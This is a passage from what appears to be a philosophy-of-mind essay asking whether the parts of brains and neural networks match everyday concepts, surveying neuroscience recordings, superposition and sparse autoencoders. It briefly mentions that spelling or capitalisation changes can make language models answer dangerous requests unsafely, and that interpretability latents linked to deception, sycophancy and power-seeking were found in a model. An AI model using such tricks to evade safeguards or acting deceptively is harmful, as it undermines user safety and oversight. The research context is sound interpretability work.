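*Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* reports that computer simulations of evolution with a constant goal usually produce networks that are not modular, meaning that they are not divided into separate subsystems. Even a network that starts out modular quickly gains connections that improve its performance and make it less modular. This agrees with the argument that selection acts on the whole.

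Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon obtained a different result by switching between goals that combined the same subgoals in different ways. They evolved logic circuits, which turn patterns of on and off signals into an output. A circuit might first have to report whether the signals differ in both of two pairs, and later whether they differ in at least one. Both tasks require checking each pair. Under such "modularly varying goals", the circuits evolved a module for each subgoal and kept it. When the goal changed, evolution quickly rewired the connections between the modules. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) presents a model simple enough to solve mathematically, which suggests why evolution can also be much faster under such goals than under a constant one.

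These results show that separate parts can arise without being rewarded directly, but not how often this happens in nature. In a simulation of hosts and parasites described in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, the targets also alternated, but modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, or in a version where only half of the relevant genes were involved. Changing goals are therefore not sufficient for modularity, and they may not be necessary. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes that modules can evolve when one set of genes has to produce a new pattern of activity while preserving old ones, for example in different parts of the same body. It also reports that the metabolic networks of bacteria in changing environments tend to be more modular than those of bacteria in stable ones.

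How much this helps the case for transparency depends on the subgoals. Animals have had to find food and avoid predators in many different circumstances, and everyday psychology has words for hunger and fear. If evolution produced modules for these problems, their roles might match those words fairly well. Checking whether two signals differ is also a useful subgoal, but people don't ordinarily describe one another as doing it. And it is hard to see which recurring subgoal would produce a module for believing that it will rain, since that belief can affect anything from packing a bag to postponing a wedding.

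### Systematic thought

Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that thoughts are built from parts with familiar meanings, based on how thoughts are related. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English from a phrase book might know how to say the first but not the second, because a phrase book lists every sentence separately. Native speakers never have this gap. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect the same of animals. It would be strange if we could teach an animal to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle, but never one of a triangle larger than a square.

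They call this property systematicity, and their argument from it runs roughly as follows:

1. The ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think others that are closely related in meaning.
2. The best explanation is that the mental representations of these thoughts consist of the same parts, and that each part contributes approximately the same meaning wherever it occurs.
3. So the mind contains parts with constant meanings, such as JOHN and LOVES.

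Smolensky's coffee network does not meet the condition in the second premise, because its representation of coffee changes with the scene. Fodor and Pylyshyn also consider a system with one basic feature for John as the one who loves and another for John as the one who is loved. If the features share no parts, they are no more related to each other than either is to "has a handle", and a system could easily have one without the other.

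Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument does not establish full transparency. Parts for JOHN and LOVES would match everyday concepts, but would not by themselves amount to a belief about John. Fodor and Pylyshyn also accept that a connectionist network could implement a classical system, so the constant meanings might belong to patterns rather than single units.

Connectionists have disputed the second premise. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied that many connectionists had tried to build structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. That reply faces a dilemma that McLaughlin sets out in *Systematicity redux*. A connectionist theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to the language of thought.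 To escape the dilemma, connectionists would need a network that thinks systematically without the kind of symbols Fodor and Pylyshyn describe.

### Symbols in the problem and in the mechanism

Griffiths and colleagues argue that, given what modern networks can do, a system's behaviour is no longer good evidence that it uses symbols. Large language models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have occurred together in training, for example by writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many prime numbers. GPT-2, a model from 2019, was built without symbols for nouns or verbs, yet about 67% of the sentences it generated had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data.

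They use a distinction by the vision scientist David Marr to explain how a network can behave like a symbolic system without being one. A description at the computational level specifies what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution would be. A description at the algorithmic level specifies which representations and steps the system uses to approximate that solution. A symbolic description can be correct at the computational level but wrong at the algorithmic level. Similarly, "subtract twice the threat from the food" describes the problem that networks A and B both solve, but only A has a unit for each quantity.

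Clark (1990), in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, discusses the same possibility for competence models, which describe the abstract structure of a solution. On the standard connectionist view, a classical competence model describes an idealised subset of a network's behaviour, but the network does not produce that behaviour by using knowledge of the model. On the "rogue" view that Clark contrasts with this, the mind has two systems, or two aspects of one system, and one of them does contain that knowledge. If the rogue view is right, a mind could have some transparent parts among many opaque ones.

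Griffiths and colleagues think networks are still less systematic than people, though the gap is smaller than ever before. For example, a change in capitalisation or spelling can make a language model respond unsafely to a dangerous request. They point out that people are not perfectly systematic either. In both people and language models, knowledge of the world interferes with judgements about whether an argument is logically valid. A mechanism that only approximates the rules may therefore describe people better than one that follows them exactly.

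Their argument weakens the case for symbols inside the system but does not show that there are none. The networks they discuss were trained on language, computer code and mathematics, which all have symbolic structure, and this may have produced symbol-like parts. They report that some researchers interpret some of these networks' internal representations as a form of symbol processing. They expect the truth to lie somewhere between a full symbolic system and none at all.

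Learned and evolved systems can have transparent parts, but if we know only that a system came to perform well as a whole, we should expect its parts not to match everyday concepts. We should be less confident of this if the system's history kept recombining subproblems that people have names for, or if its training rewarded particular parts for representing particular things. We should abandon the expectation if an investigator finds a part for RAIN-LIKELY, changes it, and sees that the system no longer takes an umbrella or brings in the washing.

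## What recordings from brains show about single cells and regions

Neuroscientists usually find out what a nerve cell does by placing a fine electrode beside it, counting its spikes and looking for what changes the count. Some cells respond so selectively that an everyday name seems to fit them. If most of the brain consisted of such cells, it might be fairly transparent, despite the general arguments about learning and evolution.

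### Cells that suggest a name

In a famous early example, *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve, which carries signals from the eye to the brain. Earlier researchers had mostly flashed small spots of light at the eye. Lettvin and colleagues suspected that such results might be true but misleading, so they also used shapes, moving objects and things a frog might eat or flee from. They placed the frog facing the inside of an aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across and moved small objects over the inner surface with a magnet on the outside.

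Lettvin and colleagues sorted nearly all the fibres into four groups. One group responds to sharp edges, one to moving edges and one to dimming. Fibres in the fourth group, the "net convexity detectors", respond when a small dark object enters their receptive field, the patch of the scene in which a stimulus can affect them, and keep responding if the object stops there. Waving a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye had no effect on such a fibre. Moving a fly-sized object across the photograph produced an excellent response, but fixing the object to the photograph and moving both together produced none. The researchers were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

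That name fits the frog's way of life better than it fits the fibre's responses. A black square slightly wider than the receptive field produced a good response when it entered corner first, although a corner is not a bug, and none when it entered side first. Objects paler than the background had almost no effect unless they cast a shadow. If the lights went out for a tenth of a second, the response to a motionless object stopped and did not return when the lights came back on, although the object was still there. Some fibres were intermediate between this group and the edge detectors.

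Lettvin and colleagues named each of the four groups of fibres after what excited it most, so the names don't describe what the frog's brain does with the signals. Deeper in the tectum, the part of the brain where the fibres end, they found no cells that responded like any of these groups. Every receptive field there was more than 30 degrees wide, compared with about 7 degrees for a convexity detector. Philosophers still disagree about whether a convexity detector's signal means "bug", "small dark thing moving" or neither.

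At about the same time, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. Many of these cells responded weakly to spots of light but strongly to a bar or an edge at a particular angle. The firing rate of one such cell is not enough to determine the angle. Suppose a "vertical-edge" cell fires 40 times a second for a bright vertical bar and 20 times for an equally bright bar that leans by 20 degrees. A fainter vertical bar might also produce 20 spikes a second, so later cells would have to combine signals from several such cells to recover the angle. The label "vertical edge" also describes something a cat sees, not something it believes or wants, so a brain could contain millions of edge cells without having a part that matched any state of everyday psychology.

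Some cells in the human temporal lobe come closer to fitting everyday descriptions. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described recordings from patients with severe epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. The patients looked at photographs of people, animals, objects and landmarks. One cell responded to very different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to other famous people. Another responded to Halle Berry, even when she was masked as Catwoman, and to her written name. A face and a written name have no visual shape in common, so researchers came to call such neurons "concept cells".

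A short session can make a cell look more selective than it is. Suppose a patient can recognise 10,000 people and things, and a certain cell responds to 50 of them. If experimenters show photographs of 100 of the 10,000, chosen at random, there is about a 60% chance that the cell will respond to none. If it responds to any, there is a 77% chance that it will respond to exactly one. The experimenters would then name the cell after that one person or thing and miss the other 49. The Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

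Even a perfectly selective cell would match a concept, not a belief. It might fire equally whether the patient thought that Aniston was in Paris or thought that she was not. It would resemble the part for JOHN in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument in this respect. Recordings like these also show what makes a cell fire but not what its firing causes, which is the other half of its functional role.

### Cells that respond to mixtures

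Many cells in the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important for tasks with changing rules, have no obvious psychological label. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, report that single cells there have mixed selectivity. For example, a cell might fire more for one picture than another, but only during one kind of memory test.

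A small calculation shows why it can be useful. Suppose that cell *a* has an activity of 1 when a light is on and 0 when it is off, and that cell *b* does the same for a tone. An animal has to press a lever when exactly one of the two signals is present. A later "readout" cell adds up weighted activities and triggers a press if the total exceeds a threshold *T*:

total = *ua* + *vb* + *c*

No choice of the weights *u* and *v* and the constant *c* will work. Each signal alone must trigger a press, so *u* + *c* and *v* + *c* must each exceed *T*, and their sum, *u* + *v* + 2*c*, must exceed 2*T*. The total must stay below *T* when neither signal is present and when both are, so *c* and *u* + *v* + *c* must each be less than *T*. Their sum is also *u* + *v* + 2*c*, which would therefore have to be both more and less than 2*T*.

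The problem disappears if a third cell has the activity *ab*, which is 1 only when both signals are present. The readout can then compute *a* + *b* − 2*ab*.

| Signals | *a* | *b* | *ab* | *a* + *b* − 2*ab* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tone alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Of the 16 possible rules for when to press the lever in these four situations, a readout cell can implement 14 using *a* and *b* alone, and all 16 if it also receives *ab*. The advantage grows with the number of signals. With three signals, a readout from three pure cells can implement only 104 of the 256 possible rules.

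The mixing has to be nonlinear, meaning that the effect of one signal depends on the other. The hidden units of network B mixed food and threat only linearly, by adding and subtracting them, so a readout could get no more from these units than from separate food and threat units.

This third cell has a plain description, "light and tone together", so mixed selectivity does not by itself make a cell opaque. But a cell without a plain description can be just as useful to the animal. For example, a cell *m* might fire 5 times a second with neither signal, 8 times with the light alone, 6 times with the tone alone and 3 times with both. No everyday phrase describes what this cell responds to, yet (*m* + 2*b* − 5)/3 gives the right answer in all four situations.

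Rigotti and colleagues looked for this advantage in recordings from monkeys that had to remember two pictures and the order in which they appeared. They could decode each aspect of the task from the whole group of cells even after removing individual cells' selectivity for that aspect from the data. They also estimated the group's dimensionality, the number of independent ways its activity varies across task conditions. Adding *ab* to *a* and *b* raises this number from two to three. In the recordings, dimensionality dropped on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. This suggests that the mixtures help the monkeys perform the task, although a lapse of attention might cause both the mistake and the drop.

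It is less clear how common strongly nonlinear cells are. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* compares two areas that both contribute to cognitive tasks and reports "only limited nonlinear selectivity" in either, with more in the prefrontal area. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, the theory of mixed selectivity implies that the weights of the different variables vary from cell to cell, so cells do not fall into distinct categories. A cell that is easy to name could then be one that happens to weight one variable much more heavily than the others.

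Some recordings show both cells whose responses are easy to name and cells whose responses are not. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys saw two numbers in turn and had to decide whether they were the same. Some prefrontal cells responded only to number, or only to the decision, while others responded to combinations. Across the whole population of cells, the researchers found a pattern that distinguished "same" from "different" regardless of which numbers the monkey had seen, even for pairs they had not used to find it. An observer might well describe the monkey as thinking that the numbers are the same, so this pattern is a better candidate for a transparent part than most single cells are. However, it is unclear whether the monkey's brain uses the pattern that the researchers detected.

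### The dispute over the motor cortex

The motor cortex sends signals towards the muscles, so its cells might be expected to have roles that are easy to state. In the 1960s, Edward Evarts trained monkeys to move their wrists against different loads and found cells whose firing followed the force of the movement more closely than the position of the wrist. In the 1980s, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded while monkeys reached in different directions. Many cells fired fastest for one preferred direction and gradually more slowly for directions further from it, approximately according to the formula

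rate = *r* + *k* cos(*θ* − *θ*₀)

Here *θ* is the direction of the reach, *θ*₀ is the cell's preferred direction, and *r* and *k* are constants. If *r* is 20 and *k* is 15, the cell fires 35 times a second for a reach in its preferred direction, 20 for one at right angles to it and 5 for one in the opposite direction. Georgopoulos and colleagues represented each cell by an arrow in its preferred direction, made the arrow longer when the cell was more active, and added up the arrows. The sum pointed close to the direction of the monkey's reach. This seemed to show that each cell encodes a direction of movement.

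But a cell that only controlled one muscle could produce the same curve. Suppose the muscle pulls the hand in direction *θ*₀. If a force *F* pushes the hand in direction *θ*, the part of that force along the muscle's line of pull is *F* cos(*θ* − *θ*₀). A cell that set the muscle's pull in proportion to this part would therefore have a preferred direction. Emanuel Todorov developed an argument of this kind in 2000. Direction, speed, force and muscle activity tend to change together in a natural reach, so a good fit with one of them does not rule out the others.

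Eberhard Fetz had raised a more basic doubt in 1992, when he questioned whether single cells code movement parameters in any recognisable way. In 2012, Mark Churchland, Krishna Shenoy and colleagues offered an alternative description, in which the activity of the whole population follows a rule that produces the next pattern from the current one. They found that the patterns tended to rotate during a reach. In the simplest case there are two quantities, *x* and *y*:

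d*x*/d*t* = −*wy*

d*y*/d*t* = *wx*

Each quantity rises and falls in a wave, and *w* sets the speed. Weighted sums of such waves can supply the changing commands a muscle needs. On this view, it is a mistake to look for the movement parameter that *x* encodes, because *x* helps generate the movement and need not stand for any feature of it.

Researchers have built devices that let paralysed people move a cursor by decoding activity in their motor cortex, often assuming that cells have preferred directions. The success of these devices does not settle whether the cells represent movement parameters such as direction or drive muscles, because engineers can decode direction even from cells whose role is to drive muscles. Even if the cells do represent movement parameters, that would not make them much easier to describe in everyday psychological terms. "Reaching to the left" is an everyday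 description of an action, but people rarely explain one another's behaviour by the force at the wrist.

### Recordings from across the brain

Researchers usually record where they already expect to find something, which makes it hard to judge how typical their cells are. The International Brain Laboratory, a group of 12 laboratories in Europe and the United States, tried to avoid this by recording across the mouse brain during a single task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 139 mice, 699 insertions of thin multi-channel probes and 279 brain areas. The recordings yielded 621,733 units, but many combined spikes from several neurons, and only 75,708 passed strict tests for being single cells.

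Mice saw a stimulus on the left or right of a screen and had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct turn earned water, and a wrong one led to a burst of noise and a two-second wait. The stimulus appeared on one side 80% of the time for a block of 20 to 100 trials, then the favoured side changed without warning. On some trials no stimulus was visible, but the mice still earned water on 58.7% of them because they took the recent odds into account. In everyday terms, they expected the stimulus on a particular side.

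Activity related to the stimulus appeared briefly in the classical visual areas, then spread to regions of the midbrain and hindbrain, where it built up gradually and also reflected the mouse's choice. Comparatively few regions and cells responded to the stimulus, but responses to the reward and activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere in the brain. If a single region did correspond to "it is about to turn the wheel", it would be hard to pick out because so many other regions contain the same information.

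This does not mean that the whole brain decides which way to turn. A mouse that is about to move may also become more alert or shift its posture, and many regions could receive signals about the movement without helping to cause it. Meshulam and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had sometimes silenced regions that seemed to take part in decisions and found little change in behaviour. Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, decoded the movements of licking mice from more than 20 regions, but many of those regions could also have reflected the movements without helping to cause them.

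Widespread signals can also coexist with specialised parts. *The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain* reports that the activity of most neurons in the imaged part of the fly's brain rose or fell with running and flailing. The activity that these behaviours did not explain occurred in small clusters of neighbouring cells, which may correspond to genetically distinct cell types. The researchers suggest that circuits with very specific jobs also receive information about what the whole animal is doing. A neuron whose activity changes with running may therefore have a specific job that has little to do with running.

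### What to call a region

Regions are difficult to describe for a different reason, because a single region often becomes active in tasks that seem to have little in common. Dewhurst discusses the left posterior lateral fusiform area, on the underside of the brain. Different research groups have found it active when people read words, categorise animals by how they look, and, more generally, process what they see or touch. A researcher who had seen only one of these results might call it a reading area or connect it with animals, depending on which result it was.

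In 2005, Cathy Price and Karl Friston used this area to argue for a new vocabulary. They wanted each function to correspond to one structure, so that a scientist could predict either from the other. The labels "reading" and "recognising animals" did not meet this requirement, so they proposed "sensorimotor integration", which is broad enough to cover all the tasks. They accepted that narrower labels are useful within a single task, but thought a label that explains every pattern of activation was more useful.

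Several philosophers have replied that the label "sensorimotor integration" is too broad to explain anything. Much of the brain combines sensory information with the control of movement, so someone told only that a region has this function could hardly guess that it was the fusiform area. The label therefore seems to fail Price and Friston's own test, because the function does not predict the structure. It also would not help a doctor foresee that damage to the area might impair reading more than, say, catching a ball. Some of the critics prefer to give a region a different function in each context, and Michael Anderson proposes describing it by a profile of its activity across many tasks.

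Revising the vocabulary can mean merging everyday categories as well as replacing them. According to Dewhurst, Agatha Lenartowicz and colleagues compared brain-imaging results for five terms that psychologists use, including working memory and response inhibition. Response selection had a distinct pattern of activation, but the researchers could not distinguish the patterns for working memory, response inhibition and cognitive control. They suggested that these three might be one function, which would then cover both remembering a phone number and stopping oneself from interrupting, plainly different things in everyday life. But they acknowledged that their data were noisy, and similar activation in a brain scan could come from different cells with different roles.

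The choice of experiments can also produce misleading labels. In *Localization and Intrinsic Function*, Rathkopf (2013) discusses a remark by other neuroscientists that the brain has no area for the tennis forehand. He explains that a forehand is a behavioural task, and no brain area has a behavioural task as its main function. Yet researchers regularly name areas after the tasks in their experiments. By 1984 there were 20 theories of what the hippocampus does. Researchers who watched rats search for a platform hidden in cloudy water proposed that it records locations, while those who tested associations between smells proposed that it supports a kind of inference. The anatomy of the hippocampus is so similar across mammals that Rathkopf thinks it probably has one function at some level of description. If so, there are many labels because researchers used different experiments, and a better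 description might still be possible.

### A test on a machine with known parts

Rathkopf's example raises a general objection to the evidence from brains, which is that the parts may have clear roles that neuroscientists' methods are too crude to find. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested such methods on the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed all its connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate each of its 3,510 transistors. Engineers know exactly how these form larger parts, such as registers, which store numbers, and adders, which add them. Jonas and Kording used the start-up of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

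They first imitated studies of brain damage by removing one transistor at a time. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and removing any of another 1,565 made no difference. The other 385 mattered to some games but not to others. Some of these mattered to only one game. They belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, which that game happened to need at that point, but a careless researcher might call them "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

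Next they treated each switch from off to on as a spike and looked for "tuning". Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as a visual cell's firing depends on the angle of an edge. None of those they examined had a direct role in setting that brightness. Average activity in different areas of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions found some real connections and missed others. When they reduced all the transistors' activity to six components, some components closely followed the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. These signals are real, but finding them explained little about how the chip processes information.

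The wiring diagram did not explain how the chip works either. An algorithm sorted the transistors into several types according to their connections, although the chip contains only one physical type. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about the worm *C. elegans*, whose complete map of neurons and connections was not enough to explain its behaviour.

These results partly support the objection, because the chip's parts have exact roles that standard methods largely missed. A neuroscientist's failure to find a clear role for a cell is therefore weak evidence that the cell has none. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they applied the methods naively and used only three games. They add that they would have learned more from removing transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They also warn against generalising from a designed chip to an evolved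 brain.

But crude methods can make a system look more transparent than it is, as well as less. The "*Donkey Kong* transistors" are not really specific to that game, and a cell that researchers name after a bug or an actress may be mislabeled in the same way. The roles that the methods missed also have nothing to do with the games. A complete explanation of the chip would describe adders and registers, and no transistor or adder has the role of making the player jump over a barrel. Better methods would therefore make the chip easier to understand, but these parts still wouldn't match the way people talk about the game.

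A match might still exist elsewhere in the machine. A game program typically stores quantities such as the player's position and remaining lives in the console's memory, and a programmer who knew where to look could read and change them. Someone who studied only the processor's transistors would miss these quantities, just as someone who recorded one cell at a time from the monkeys might miss the pattern for "same".

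## What the units and features of artificial networks show

Artificial networks are a strong test of semantic transparency. Like a brain, and unlike the games console's processor, a trained network has parts whose roles nobody designed. But researchers can read every activation in the network, change any of them and rerun the same input. A failure to find everyday roles in its parts therefore can't be blamed on limited access, though it could still be due to poor methods.

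### Units with names and units without

Early analyses of small networks sometimes found properties that were easy to name. Berkeley's *Connectionism Reconsidered* discusses a network that he and his colleagues analysed in 1995, which had learned to judge whether simple arguments are valid. The task requires sensitivity to an argument's main connective, such as "if" or "or". The researchers plotted the activations of the hidden units and found interpretable bands. The network had become sensitive to the main connective and had developed "rules" that in many cases closely resembled the ones logic students learn.

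Berkeley suggests that some problems may have few solutions, or only one. The argument that many arrangements of parts work equally well would be much weaker for those problems. He leaves the question of how many solutions exist to experiments. Logic is also a favourable case, because people had already defined the task in terms of connectives.

Larger networks differ in how many of their units respond to a single thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that many units in the early layers of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, clearly do so, responding to a curve, for example. Such units seem to be rare in large language models. Many units respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these units polysemantic. Polysemantic units resemble the brain cells with mixed selectivity, except that the things they respond to need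 not belong to one task.

A unit can respond to more than one feature because the feature directions are rotated relative to the units' axes. In network B, the directions for food and threat are at right angles, but each hidden unit responds to both. This can also happen when a network encodes more features than it has units, because the directions then have to overlap. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition.

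A "feature" here need not have an everyday name. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties that people can understand, but rejected this because a network might learn something useful that nobody yet understands, such as a chemical structure that helps predict how proteins fold. They tentatively preferred to count a property as a feature if a large enough network would reliably have a unit dedicated to it.

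### Three features in two units

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate superposition with three colours stored in two units. Each colour has a direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

red = (1, 0)

green = (−0.5, 0.87)

blue = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later part of the network reads out a colour by using the numbers in that colour's direction as weights for the two units. If only red is present, the units' activations are 1 and 0, so the readout is 1 for red and −0.5 for both green and blue. Clipping negative values to zero removes the false signals for green and blue.

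| Colours present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Readouts (red, green, blue) | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Red and green | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The first unit responds to all three colours. Its activation rises for red and falls by the same amount for green and for blue, so this unit alone cannot distinguish green from blue. No single unit represents green, although we have a word for it and the network stores it without error when it occurs alone.

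When two colours are present, the readouts identify the right ones but at half strength. A more elaborate decoder could determine the colours exactly from the two numbers, as long as there are never more than two colours present. When all three are equally strong, they cancel out and no decoder can recover them.

Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, that is, usually absent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the benefit for one unit and two features, each present with probability *p*. If the unit stores one feature and the network always treats the other as absent, the average squared error is *p*. If the unit instead stores one feature as +1 and the other as −1, errors occur only when both are present, and the average is 2*p*². For features present 1% of the time, sharing the unit reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

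Training alone can produce such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. With dense features, the networks stored only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is "very unclear" how far these results apply to real networks.

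### Extracting features

The colour example is easy because its directions are known. In a real network researchers have to estimate them, and since about 2023 the most popular tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Researchers run the original network on a large amount of text and record the pattern of activations, *h*, in one layer for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Recent experiments have used 500 million tokens for a single autoencoder.
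2. The autoencoder passes each pattern through hidden units called latents. There are usually many more latents than units in the recorded layer. Latent *i* multiplies the recorded activations by its weights *u*ᵢ, adds a constant and clips negative results to zero: *z*ᵢ = max(0, *u*ᵢ·*h* + *b*ᵢ).
3. Each latent has a direction, *D*ᵢ, in the original activation space. The autoencoder rebuilds the pattern by adding up these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation: *ĥ* = *z*₁*D*₁ + *z*₂*D*₂ + … + *c*.
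4. Training reduces the squared difference between *h* and *ĥ*, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' activations. The penalty keeps most latents at zero on any one token.
5. A person or another language model looks at the passages that activate a latent most strongly and writes a label for it.
6. To test the label, researchers raise the latent's activation or set it to zero, feed the altered pattern back into the original network and see how its output changes.

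In the colour example, an ideal autoencoder would have one latent each for red, green and blue. These latents would have obvious names, although the units would still be opaque.

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, using up to 33.5 million latents. Some latents seemed to respond to deception, sycophancy and power-seeking, terms people use to describe one another. Raising selected latents changed the model's output in line with their labels. Shi and colleagues point out that these examples were selected for their success and that the strength of each change was tuned by hand. Templeton and colleagues believed they had found only a tiny fraction of the model's features.

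The penalty in step 4 can make a good label fail in particular cases. Suppose a network has one direction for "begins with S" and another for the word "short". If an autoencoder has a latent for each direction, both activate on "short", for a total activation of 2. But if the "short" latent's direction also includes the S direction, the "begins with S" latent can stay at zero on that word. The reconstruction is equally exact, and the total activation falls to 1.

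In what researchers call absorption, a latent fails to activate on a case it would be expected to cover because a more specific latent covers it instead. Shi and colleagues describe an example in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, in which one latent was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short". Setting the latent for "short" to zero at that word sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, and no other latent had a comparable effect. A latent labelled "deception" might similarly be inactive on one kind of lie because a more specific latent covers it.

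### How far the features can be trusted

People can also find convincing labels for directions that mean little. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of sentences that scored highest on individual units or along random directions in BERT, an earlier language model. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for units and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of sentences chosen at random. The highest-scoring sentences along almost any direction have something in common.

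Automatic scoring has a similar weakness. In 2026 Korznikov and colleagues kept part of an autoencoder at or near its random starting values and trained the rest. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on a test of how well labels predict when latents are active, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. They also did about as well as fully trained ones on one test of editing the model's output. But learned directions matter for some tasks. In the earlier example in which John gives Mary a drink, random directions gave much poorer control over which name the model chose.

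Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. Two common designs of autoencoder reproduced about two-thirds of the variation in the data, but each had latents close to only 3 of the directions. Another design recovered nearly all of them. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as is likely for features in real text, the designs recovered between 7% and 43% of the directions. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the latents are the network's own features.

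Board games let researchers check what they find in a trained network against known answers. Adam Karvonen and colleagues applied autoencoders to a network that had learned to predict chess moves from written game records. They used the latents to reconstruct facts about the board, such as where the pieces stood, and scored 0.85 out of 1. Latents from an untrained network with random weights scored 0.01, so the autoencoders had found something the chess network had learned. But linear probes, which are simple decoders each trained to find one named property, scored 0.98.

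Latents can also differ between training runs. In one comparison of two autoencoders trained from different starting points on the same GPT-2 activations, 94% of the latents in the first had a similar direction in the second. In 2026 Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that reappeared across runs carried most of the useful information. Most of the others responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but as a group they covered much the same part of activation space in each run. A label for one of these unstable latents may therefore describe how one autoencoder happened to divide that space rather than a lasting part of the network.

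For concepts that people can name in advance, simpler methods often work better than latents. One method subtracts the average activations on texts without a concept from the average on texts that contain it. In a 2025 comparison covering 500 concepts, Wu and colleagues found that this method detected concepts better than latents did. It was also better at steering a model's output towards a concept, scoring 0.239 against 0.165 on a scale up to 2. Asking for the concept in a prompt scored 0.894. Jørgensen and Hansen showed in 2026 that choosing latents more carefully improves steering considerably, though prompting remained ahead.

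The best argument for latents is that they can reveal something researchers did not know to look for. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to identify professions from short texts chosen so that gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then read the labels of 67 latents that affected the result in a small model and switched off 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On new texts without this bias, accuracy for the group with the worst results rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Switching off 55 latents at random made no difference. The labels were good enough to separate gender from profession, although the person reading them knew what the task was.

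Another approach is to change the original network by forcing most of its weights to zero during training. Each unit then has few connections to trace. But a unit with few connections may still have a role that is hard to describe in everyday terms. Network B, for example, has only six connections, and no everyday phrase describes either of its hidden units.

### Tracing what features do

A label based on the passages that activate a latent doesn't describe what the latent causes, so researchers use attribution graphs to study its effects. To make one, they replace parts of a model with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate a layer's computation instead of just reproducing its activations. The graph shows how strongly each latent affected later latents and the output on one prompt. It also contains "error nodes", which represent whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce.

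These graphs are incomplete. Shi and colleagues report that in an 18-layer model, the best transcoders accounted for 61% of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength, and paths through error nodes accounted for the rest. The graphs also omit how the model selects which earlier words to draw information from. Anthropic's researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 and judged that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

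In May 2026 an update from the same research programme tested whether such connections improve on labels. The researchers grouped latents that were active on similar passages and seemed to promote similar words. They asked a language model which latent in each group would steer a given prompt, and scored its rankings on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when given only example passages. Adding each latent's connections to later latents improved the score to 0.381, and adding the promoted words as well improved it to 0.355. Two latents can therefore fit the same label but have different effects, and their connections reveal only some of the difference.

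### Representations that a model can put into words

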